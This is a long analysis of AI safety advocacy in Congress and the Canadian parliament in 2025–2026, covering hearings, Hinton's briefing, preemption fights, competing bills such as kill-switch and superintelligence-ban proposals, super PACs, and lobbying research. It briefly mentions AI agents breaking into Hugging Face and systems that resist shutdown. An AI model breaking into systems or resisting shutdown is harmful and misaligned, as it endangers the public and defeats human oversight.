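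In May 2024 the four organisers published a report that drew on the forums. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the report emphasised new funding for AI and said little about guardrails. It did include the senators' request for committees to assess artificial general intelligence, which may partly reflect the December forum. The Senate released no full record of the discussions, so outsiders can't trace the request to a particular speaker.

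Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy helped to defeat AI legislation, because the press and public understood little about the proposals or the need to act. The evidence for this is weak. Blumenthal and Hawley held three public hearings, and their framework did not become law either. Schumer's explanation was that Republicans had walked away from negotiations.

Rotenberg and Hickok have a personal interest in open hearings, since he has testified dozens of times and she testified to the House Oversight Committee in 2023. In June 2023, they and the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) asked Schumer to open his meetings to the public. Their concern about fairness is still valid, because an advocacy group can't answer a claim it never heard. They now want whoever leads the new Democratic majority in the Senate to avoid closed meetings on AI.

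### The House roundtable of April 2026

Burlison's subcommittee brought company executives, academics and policy experts together with lawmakers to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". A news account on a Democratic member's website, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), lists Beall, George Washington University law professor Spencer Overton and ITIF founder Robert Atkinson among the speakers.

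Members raised subjects including pornographic deepfakes, military uses of AI and the war with Iran. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. But another Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible rules in time.

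Atkinson responded to the worry about destruction, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he also urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. A safety advocate could cite that answer to a sceptical legislator's office, because Atkinson supports one of the movement's requests without sharing its view of the danger.

Crane's question is good evidence that a Republican with no prominent role in AI policy was thinking about catastrophic risk five months before the alarm in September. Members may speak more freely when they aren't divided into sides and limited to five-minute turns. But the account does not link the roundtable to any bill or later hearing, so it shows only that members were willing to talk.

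### Sanders's briefing of September 2026

Before he held a closed event, Sanders livestreamed a panel on 29 April with four researchers from China and the United States, including Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that all four thought prominent warnings about AI were not exaggerated, including the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

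In September, Sanders invited his fellow senators to a private, one-hour briefing with Tegmark, Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. His letter cited Jacob Coxon's post (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the day Curi's report appeared, to urge them to pass safety legislation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

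None of Sanders's three speakers worked for an AI company. This made the briefing very different from the five hearings counted above, but it also meant nobody was there to argue the other side. A senator who doubted the risk could dismiss the briefing as one-sided more easily than a hearing where each party had chosen witnesses.

Hinton told lawmakers that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. He also called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC News report. He repeated his warning to reporters after the closed-door meeting, so the public heard part of the argument.

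It is unclear how many Republicans attended the briefing, because press coverage did not give attendance by party. Curi called it bipartisan a week before it took place, when the word could describe only the invitations. Cirrone (2026) also called it bipartisan afterwards in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, an interview with Tegmark, who wants an "FDA for AI" modelled on the American drug regulator.

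Two members' reactions are on record, but they don't settle how advocates gain access to legislators in either party. The Turkish report *Yapay zekanın babası" uyardı. "Bir şeyler yapmazsak kontrolden çıkacak* (NTV, 2026) quotes Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, as saying that people must control AI and not the reverse. According to an AI-generated summary published with *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) in the Greek edition of HuffPost, Hinton proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, feared it would hurt innovation. It is unclear from the summary whether Paul was in the room, and HuffPost warns that such summaries may contain errors.

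A week after the briefing, Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders had been planning the bill before Hinton spoke, so the briefing probably did more to help him promote it than to change his mind. By 29 September, talks on a separate bipartisan bill had stalled, and senators might not introduce one before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

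Before the briefing, AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on the bipartisan bill's unpublished text, Semafor reported. Groups that staff ask to comment on a draft have a chance to change specific words, which witnesses at public hearings rarely get.

### Testifying in Canada

ControlAI's staff testified at a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea lists himself and a colleague among the witnesses, along with Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Bourgon, Connor Leahy and David Krueger. Leahy runs an AI company that works on safety, and Krueger is an academic. The list ends with "and more", so the share of witnesses from safety groups can't be calculated from it, but it includes at least five people from such groups, compared with one across the five American hearings.

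In Canada, by contrast, members of each party on a House of Commons committee propose witnesses, and the committee or a small steering group decides whom to invite. Liberals, Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec, all had committee seats after the 2025 election. An advocate ignored by one party could therefore try the other two, and a small party could propose a witness without controlling the committee.

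ControlAI says that its work led to the hearings, which would be impressive given that it had only one employee in Canada. But it makes this claim in a post that also invites donors to get in touch, and Andrea does not say which members proposed the hearings or which parties supported them. Canadian legislators may already have planned to study AI, in which case ControlAI might have influenced the choice of witnesses more than the decision to hold hearings.

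## Keeping support from both parties through bills and elections

In 2025 Republicans and Democrats together twice stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to reduce catastrophic risk. Members could reject a proposal without agreeing on anything else, but to pass a law they had to agree on how strict it should be and whether states could still make their own rules. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but they would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

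### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, congressional Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House approved it in May as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate's version. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but allows only provisions that affect the federal budget. To meet that requirement, Cruz made federal grants for AI and broadband conditional on states observing the moratorium.

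The broadband grants gave opponents of the moratorium a new argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocacy groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose money from the entire $42 billion broadband programme, not just from the $500 million meant for AI. A senator from a rural state could object to that without having an opinion on AI.

In June 2025, 260 state legislators from both parties also signed a letter asking Congress to drop the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. These officials were defending their own powers as well as a position on AI, and the governors' opposition made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the White House.

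The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the moratorium's strongest Republican critics in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so these four and all 47 Democrats would have made a majority of 51. Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Advocacy groups replied that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists because of a loophole in the text.

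Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. In a statement quoted by Axios (2025), she said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove it. On 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep the moratorium.

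The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because he had already lost. The moratorium's main supporters had not changed their minds either. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers among them.

Advocates probably helped, since they publicised the threat to broadband money and attacked the compromise shortly before Blackburn withdrew from it. But she was already the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, and more than 100 consumer and children's groups had joined the campaign. AI safety groups therefore applied only part of the pressure, and the arguments Blackburn repeated were about children and musicians, not loss of control over AI.

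The campaign also built relationships between state legislators of different parties. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told Privacy Daily that the moratorium had brought state legislators from both parties closer together on technology policy (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). An AI safety group that worked with Republican state officials in 2025 could ask them for introductions to their states' members of Congress.

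### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again to pass the AI moratorium in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, dates the first reports of the plan to 17 November and Trump's public support for it to the next day. In the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*, Senate majority leader John Thune called the plan controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in". Republican leaders then dropped it.

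*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the block's removal to a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. The group had lobbied against the block, so it had an interest in claiming a victory. Thune's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that the plan lacked the votes. In December Trump signed an order, which did not require a vote in Congress, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

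In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer more in return. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* describes a package that Blackburn was negotiating in June. It could have included the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks in app stores, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers deepfakes. In exchange, federal law would have replaced state AI laws, but only on the subjects the package covered.

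Blackburn's position was consistent with what she had said in 2025, that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. But her package still lacked Trump's support after he met her and Cruz in July, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. House Republicans were working on a weaker children's bill.

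Her negotiations show how a coalition against preemption can split. White House offices met children's safety groups in June and reportedly expressed support for some of the bills those groups wanted. A children's group might reasonably accept limits on some state AI laws in return, but an AI safety group would gain little from that trade. The two kinds of groups were allies in 2025 because the moratorium offered neither of them anything.

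By mid-2026 the parties disagreed more about what Congress should provide in return for overriding state laws than about whether federal law could ever override them. Ted Lieu told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing" (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). House majority leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

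### Five approaches to a federal law

The table compares the main federal proposals on catastrophic risk. Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar never published the text of their proposal, so its row relies on press accounts of a draft.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Effect on state AI laws | Support and criticism | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment; the Energy Department runs the programme | No override reported | Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI cites it as a serious proposal | Introduced in autumn 2025; not close to a floor vote in September 2026 |
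| AI Kill Switch Act, also called the AI Off Switch Act | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down; Homeland Security may order a shutdown | No override reported | John Kennedy (R) offered a rival bill that leaves control to companies | Lieu planned in November to push for it |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports; Commerce may suspend a model | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | 11 co-sponsors from both parties; some Democrats and safety advocates dislike the override | Trahan was rewriting it in November |
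| Senate draft | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | A duty to take reasonable precautions; government auditors may test models | Blocks states from enforcing laws on certain risks | Cantwell (D) wanted a stronger standard | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence; a pause on advanced development until a safety agency exists | No override reported | Ro Khanna (D) co-sponsored it; Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed (D) built on it | Introduced in both chambers in September |

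The first four proposals all let the government either inspect advanced models or stop one in an emergency, and each has sponsors from both parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Despite this strong power, the bill's critics mostly object to its treatment of state law.

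The sponsors disagree more about which part of government should be in charge. According to Roll Call, Trahan told an audience in September that the Commerce Department would work in the open, unlike security agencies. Hawley preferred the Energy Department, whose laboratories already work on nuclear weapons. He said his bill would formalise tests the administration was already doing informally, which may be the easiest argument to make to a Republican president.

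Sanders's bill goes much further. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut them down. AI agents had already broken into Hugging Face by September 2026, so existing systems had shown some of the abilities in the definition. Supporters could use that to argue that the ban was urgent, while a Republican opposed to a moratorium could say it showed that the bill would stop work already under way.

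An office that says it supports a "kill switch" could mean Senator Kennedy's bill, which would require a shutdown mechanism but leave control of it to companies, or Lieu's, which would let the government order a shutdown. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill on 16 September. Any single senator can block a unanimous consent request.

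All unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sponsors must then reintroduce them and recruit co-sponsors again, so a Republican who signed on to the FRONTIER Act in 2026 has made no commitment to its successor.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

In early September the Senate draft looked like the proposal most likely to pass. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought no other bill could succeed before 2027 and said senators might introduce this one as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties did not agree on the text and that his committee could not consider it until after the election.

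The negotiators had chosen an outline but not settled how it would work. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send auditors to test their products. It was unclear which steps would count as reasonable. The government could also try to block an unsafe model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

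The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing. She had given the negotiators feedback but was not one of them in mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a wider dispute about how far the bill should go.

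Cantwell's opposition mattered because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Republicans had 53. Klobuchar's support gave the bill a Democratic sponsor, but it needed at least six more Democrats, some of whom would look to Cantwell for advice. An advocate who had briefed only the three negotiators would have missed her.

Politics outside the committee gave the negotiators little reason to hurry. The Senate had few working days left before the election, and the Republican whip, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Trump had suggested that existing law already gave him enough power over AI companies, so he might have vetoed the bill even after senators made difficult concessions. Many Democrats had preferred since June to wait until after the election, when they could claim more credit for a law, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

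Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a later summary of reporting by Punchbowl News, blamed a dispute with Anthropic. It said the company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic therefore wanted one part of the bill to be stricter and another to be weaker. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. It seems to date from late October, so it may explain why the talks did not recover, but not why they stalled in September.

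Disagreements over how strong the federal standard should be and how to treat state law probably hurt the talks most, since the same two issues caused trouble for the FRONTIER Act. Lack of time then made a compromise harder, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether the senators would have agreed if they had had another month.

Cruz's part in the talks is still surprising given his record. In 2024 he blocked several AI bills that had support from both parties and from industry, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One would have established the government's AI Safety Institute in law. He saw these bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. Two years later he was negotiating a duty to prevent harm, and in November he said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press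 report republished by WFTV. An advocacy group that had stopped contacting his office in 2024 would have had to start again just when he was willing to negotiate.

### Why Trahan might proceed without Obernolte

Trahan and Obernolte's partnership began with a compromise over preemption. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the 269-page discussion draft they published that month, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would set rules for the largest developers and override some state laws for three years. Obernolte could show Republicans that companies would get a national rule, and Trahan could show Democrats that the override would end.

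By late June the pair's compromise draft had no support from party leaders in either chamber, and unions, civil liberties groups and several important House Democrats opposed it, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The pair turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act and gained co-sponsors from both parties, but kept the three-year override.

In November Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require companies to report more safety incidents, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

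The earlier version of the bill would have let developers follow one federal rule on AI development and ignore stricter state rules for three years. The change to preemption would make federal law a minimum, so developers would still have to obey any stricter law in California or New York. Companies would lose the main benefit that made a federal bill attractive to them and to many Republicans.

The election explains why Trahan could risk making the change. While Republicans ran the House, a Democrat needed a Republican partner to have any chance of a committee vote. From January, Democratic chairs will decide which bills get votes, and a bill that leaves stricter state laws alone should appeal to more Democrats. This explanation is an inference from the timing, since the report did not give her reasons. Obernolte could still agree to the changes.

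Trahan's decision will be a good test of why Republicans supported her bill. If Obernolte and the other Republican co-sponsors leave over preemption alone, they wanted a national rule more than a safety law. Any who stay will have shown advocates that they care enough about the risk to accept stricter state laws.

### Super PACs and the Bores primary

AI companies and their critics also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The two largest groups, Leading the Future and Public First Action, had raised over $200 million by the end of June and spent at least $44 million of it, by CNBC's count. Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart lead Public First Action, a nonprofit with several political committees.

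| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Money spent by the end of June 2026 | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Perplexity and others | Anthropic ($20 million); others undisclosed |
| Races in which it backed a candidate | 28 | 11 |
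| Primary results | 25 wins, one loss, two still to come | Every candidate won except Alex Bores |
| View on state laws | Wants one national framework | Supports state laws, but would accept preemption under a comprehensive federal law |

Both groups support Democrats and Republicans, though CNBC did not break down their candidates by party. Their high success rates are weak evidence of influence, because groups that want allies in Congress often back candidates who are likely to win anyway. The figures also stop before the general election, by which time Carson expected his group to have spent money in 50 to 60 races. Anthropic's gift paid for public education on AI policy, not election spending, according to a spokesman.

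Leading the Future and Public First Action opposed each other most directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a state assemblyman, had helped lead the effort to pass the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, equal to about a third of its reported spending on primaries. Public First Action supported him, but he lost.

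The groups disagreed about less than the $8 million spent against Bores suggests. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded New York legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting rules and penalties before she signed it, and Leading the Future supported the final version. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. Bores might have lost the crowded primary without that spending, but other legislators could still conclude that sponsoring a strict AI law attracts expensive opposition.

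Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a House seat in San Francisco. Michigan elected El-Sayed to the Senate and William Lawrence, who called for a pause in AI development, to the House. All three are Democrats, so the new supporters of strict AI laws in Congress came mostly from one party.

The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign shows what AI companies hope to achieve. The industry's main super PAC spent about $200 million on candidates from both parties, and Congress then passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted. CNBC attributes the law to the spending, but Republicans also won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, which would have helped the industry anyway.

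Spending on both parties can keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, but it doesn't make a group neutral. A candidate who lost to Public First Action's choice has a reason to distrust its allies. Carson was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress, so a legislator's office might not separate the lobbying from the campaign spending. A safety group that does no election work should say so at the first meeting.

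Legislators who receive money from Leading the Future can still engage with safety groups, since Leading the Future supported several founding members of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in January. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. These numbers are minimums, because Democrats disagree among themselves about preemption and a ban. Only eight House Republicans joined the safety caucus when it began.

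The state results may make preemption harder to settle. Democrats gained six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011, and took full control of six more state governments. These states can now pass AI laws without Republican votes. This may make congressional Republicans more eager for a federal override, and it gives Democrats more state laws to protect. The Republican governors who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium might be less willing to defend laws that come mainly from Democratic states.

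Export controls had the clearest support from both parties after the election. In November Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported using the defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Republicans who rejected domestic rules because they thought the rules would help China could accept export controls because these restrict China directly. The controls would affect who can build powerful AI, but they would not require American developers to test models or shut them down.

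### The dispute over select committees

Democrats also disagreed about whether AI should have its own committee. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Many select committees can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor, so they rely on the standing committees that already cover the subject to advance legislation.

LaCasse reported in September that Bill Foster and Lieu had led the push in the House for a select committee with subpoena power, and that Jeffries was open to it. In October Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule it out. By November some incoming chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' authority.

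The Senate dispute became part of a leadership contest. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to create a select committee. He complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything", three years after Democrats formed a working group on AI. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted details first, and Sanders did not commit. Cruz said that taking AI away from committees such as his made "no sense".

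Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He had not taken a position on the committee, and Congress remained undecided three days later, according to the Associated Press.

A select committee would give advocates one group of staff who work on AI all year, saving small organisations a lot of time. It could also get Republicans involved in AI, as the evenly divided House task force did in 2024. But companies could lobby it just as easily, and party leaders would choose its members. If the committee could not write laws, advocates would still need the staff of Energy and Commerce in the House and Commerce in the Senate, who might resent a rival. Until party leaders decide whether to create a select committee, it is safer for advocates to build contacts on the existing ones.

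### The new majority or Republican partners

Working mainly with Democrats has an advantage because they will control the committees in both chambers and can investigate without Trump's approval. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to examine. An advocate who helps staff prepare a hearing on this subject could get facts on the public record even if Congress passes no law.

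A Democratic bill could also be stronger. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced one without a Republican in 2026, so they did not have to give up state laws to keep a Republican cosponsor. If Trump vetoed a bill like this, Democrats could campaign on it in 2028 and pass it under a new president. But that plan would delay the law by at least two years, and Republicans would be on record as having voted against AI safety.

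The main reason to keep Republican partners is their votes, since no AI bill can become law over Trump's objection without dozens of Republicans. Republican legislators might also be able to change his mind, but there is much less evidence for this. His July meeting with Cruz and Blackburn produced no endorsement, even though their package contained the preemption he wanted. In late September, after Thune had spent weeks on a bill, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

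Republicans have had more success in stopping Trump. Their opposition was essential to the defeat of the moratorium in July 2025, and the White House failed again when it tried to pass one through the defence bill that December. A few Republican defectors were enough to block those plans, but a safety law would need many more Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

Trump has accepted voluntary versions of some of these measures, in his June order on sharing new models and the September accord on audits, though The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* describes him as preferring self-regulation even then. A Republican sponsor could present a testing law as making Trump's policy permanent, as Hawley already does. That would be harder with a bill that began as a Democratic attack on the president.

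Advocates were hopeful in December. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits of all frontier developers, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. Phil Aroneanu, whose new group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, expected Republican resistance to collapse suddenly. There is little evidence yet for either prediction beyond the interest of a few Republicans and the concern voters express in polls.

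A small group should probably spend most of its time on Democratic committee staff in early 2027, because they will choose the first hearings and draft the first bills. But it should try to get a Republican sponsor for each bill before it is introduced, when the text can still change. Testing and incident reporting are the best places to start, since Republicans have already sponsored bills on both. Preemption is the hardest issue, and a group that insists on settling it first may lose partners in both parties.

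## Judging whether access changed what legislators did

AI safety advocates have shown that they can get meetings and signatures, but nobody has measured how much these changed what legislators did. In experiments on other subjects, messages from constituents raised support for two state bills by 12 to 20 percentage points, while lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect in four trials. Congress's surge of AI proposals in September 2026 followed several alarming events, so it is weak evidence that earlier briefings worked. A group could learn more by choosing at random which offices to approach first.

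### Why counts of meetings and signatures mislead

Legislators who already worry about AI are more likely to accept a meeting and more likely to sign something afterwards. A high signing rate therefore partly reflects what they thought before the meeting. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) found a similar pattern in Congress on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Conservative groups were more likely to lobby members from conservative districts, and lobbying had only modest effects on votes. The study used campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it did not observe meetings directly.

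Groups also choose which results to publish, and comparisons between campaigns can have the same selection bias. The eight campaigns that lgonza compared with ControlAI's were all well known and relatively successful, so a campaign that briefed 150 MPs and achieved nothing would not have been included. The comparison can show which successful campaign recruited fastest, but not how often recruiting legislators leads to a law.

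Outside events also make the effect of access hard to judge, because they reach every office at once, including those no advocate has briefed. Legislators hear from staff, constituents, colleagues and the media too. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* notes that this range of sources makes it very hard to tell whether one piece of information affected a vote.

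Researchers know even less about whether lobbying affects what happens to whole bills. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, explain that few legislatures systematically publish which groups lobbied on each bill. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Unlike Congress's lobbying reports, these records show whether groups supported or opposed a bill.

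### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists usually aim to help allied legislators do more. Lobbyists give them research, draft amendments and speeches, and information about how colleagues plan to vote. This would explain the preference for lobbying allies that Hojnacki and Kimball found, which looks wasteful if the aim is to change minds.

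"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" assumes that a legislator's office has a fixed amount of staff time. Staff can make progress on one issue, such as AI, only by taking time from others, and the legislator divides their time in the way she values most. A lobbyist's help lets the office achieve more with the same staff, even if it doesn't change the legislator's opinions.

How much of the benefit goes to the lobbyist's issue depends on the kind of help. If a lobbyist writes a speech that a legislator already planned to give, her staff save time and may spend most of it on health care or farming. If the lobbyist suggests an amendment that the staff must help develop, the office benefits only if it moves staff time to AI. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient also contributes, and they consider it the more realistic case.

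The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on the allies who care most about the issue or have the most power to advance it, such as committee leaders and members of the majority, and that they will avoid opponents and seldom approach uncommitted members, who might waste the help. It also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that can't offer campaign money or votes, which may explain how small AI safety groups got so many meetings.

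A group that meets mostly allies could have influence that a list of supporters wouldn't reveal. An ally might have backed a safety bill anyway, but without the group's help she might not have had time to write an amendment or recruit co-sponsors. ControlAI gave this kind of help when it helped draft Alex Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns, though it is unclear what Sobel would have written alone. Groups should keep dated copies of the drafts they send, so that others can compare them with what the legislator later proposes.

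The theory also implies that a group has more influence when its allies have more power, so from January 2027 the same help should achieve more in Democratic offices and less in Republican ones.

The theory fits catastrophic risk imperfectly because, in the basic model, legislators already know what they want. A staffer who has never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't yet share a goal with the advocate, so the advocate has to use the first briefing to persuade. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when a legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. In 2026, many offices had weak preferences on the issue, but few AI safety bills were close to a vote.

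### Experiments with constituents' messages

The best evidence that contact can change votes comes from two experiments in state legislatures. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with two public health groups that supported a bill on smoke-free workplaces. He randomly chose which legislators the groups' supporters would email, then compared how the two sets of legislators voted. He published the results in 2009 as *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*

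*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that reviews this research, reports that legislators in the email group received about three messages each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. That is a large effect for three emails, but each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three messages about one bill may have been unusual.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested whether phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators more likely to support a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A nonprofit that supported the bill phoned voters, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. Being assigned any calls raised a legislator's probability of supporting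 the bill by about 12 percentage points, and the larger numbers of calls had no clear additional effect.

Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, wrote that the effect of these contacts did not depend on the legislator's party, but the evidence for this is limited. Of the ten traits tested, only being a Republican made a statistically significant difference to the effect, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The experiment included fewer than 150 Michigan legislators, too few to show that the two parties responded equally.

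These results are hard to apply to Congress, where each House member represents about 760,000 people. In 2013, members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. *Writing Your Representatives* scaled up the state results and estimated that changing the outcome of one congressional vote would take a median of 2.2 million messages, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million.

By that estimate, the 195,000 messages ControlAI reports would have had roughly a one in ten chance of changing one outcome if they had all concerned the same upcoming vote. But they asked for a ban on superintelligence, on which Congress held no vote. Email has also become less informative to legislators. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, sending 10,000 messages now costs about as much as sending 100, and offices have had to find new ways to interpret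 the many duplicates.

### Experiments with lobbyists' briefings

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested a kind of lobbying closer to what AI safety groups do. In four trials across two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the North, three lobbyists gave randomly selected legislators factual information about pending bills or budget items. The researchers then counted how often legislators publicly supported the proposals.

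| Trial | Who gave the information | Legislators | Measure of support | Support without the information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | A disabled veteran, in person | 81 | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| May 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | 210 | Tweeting support for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 | Tweeting support for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
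| March 2018 | The president of a colleges' association, by email | 196 | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% |

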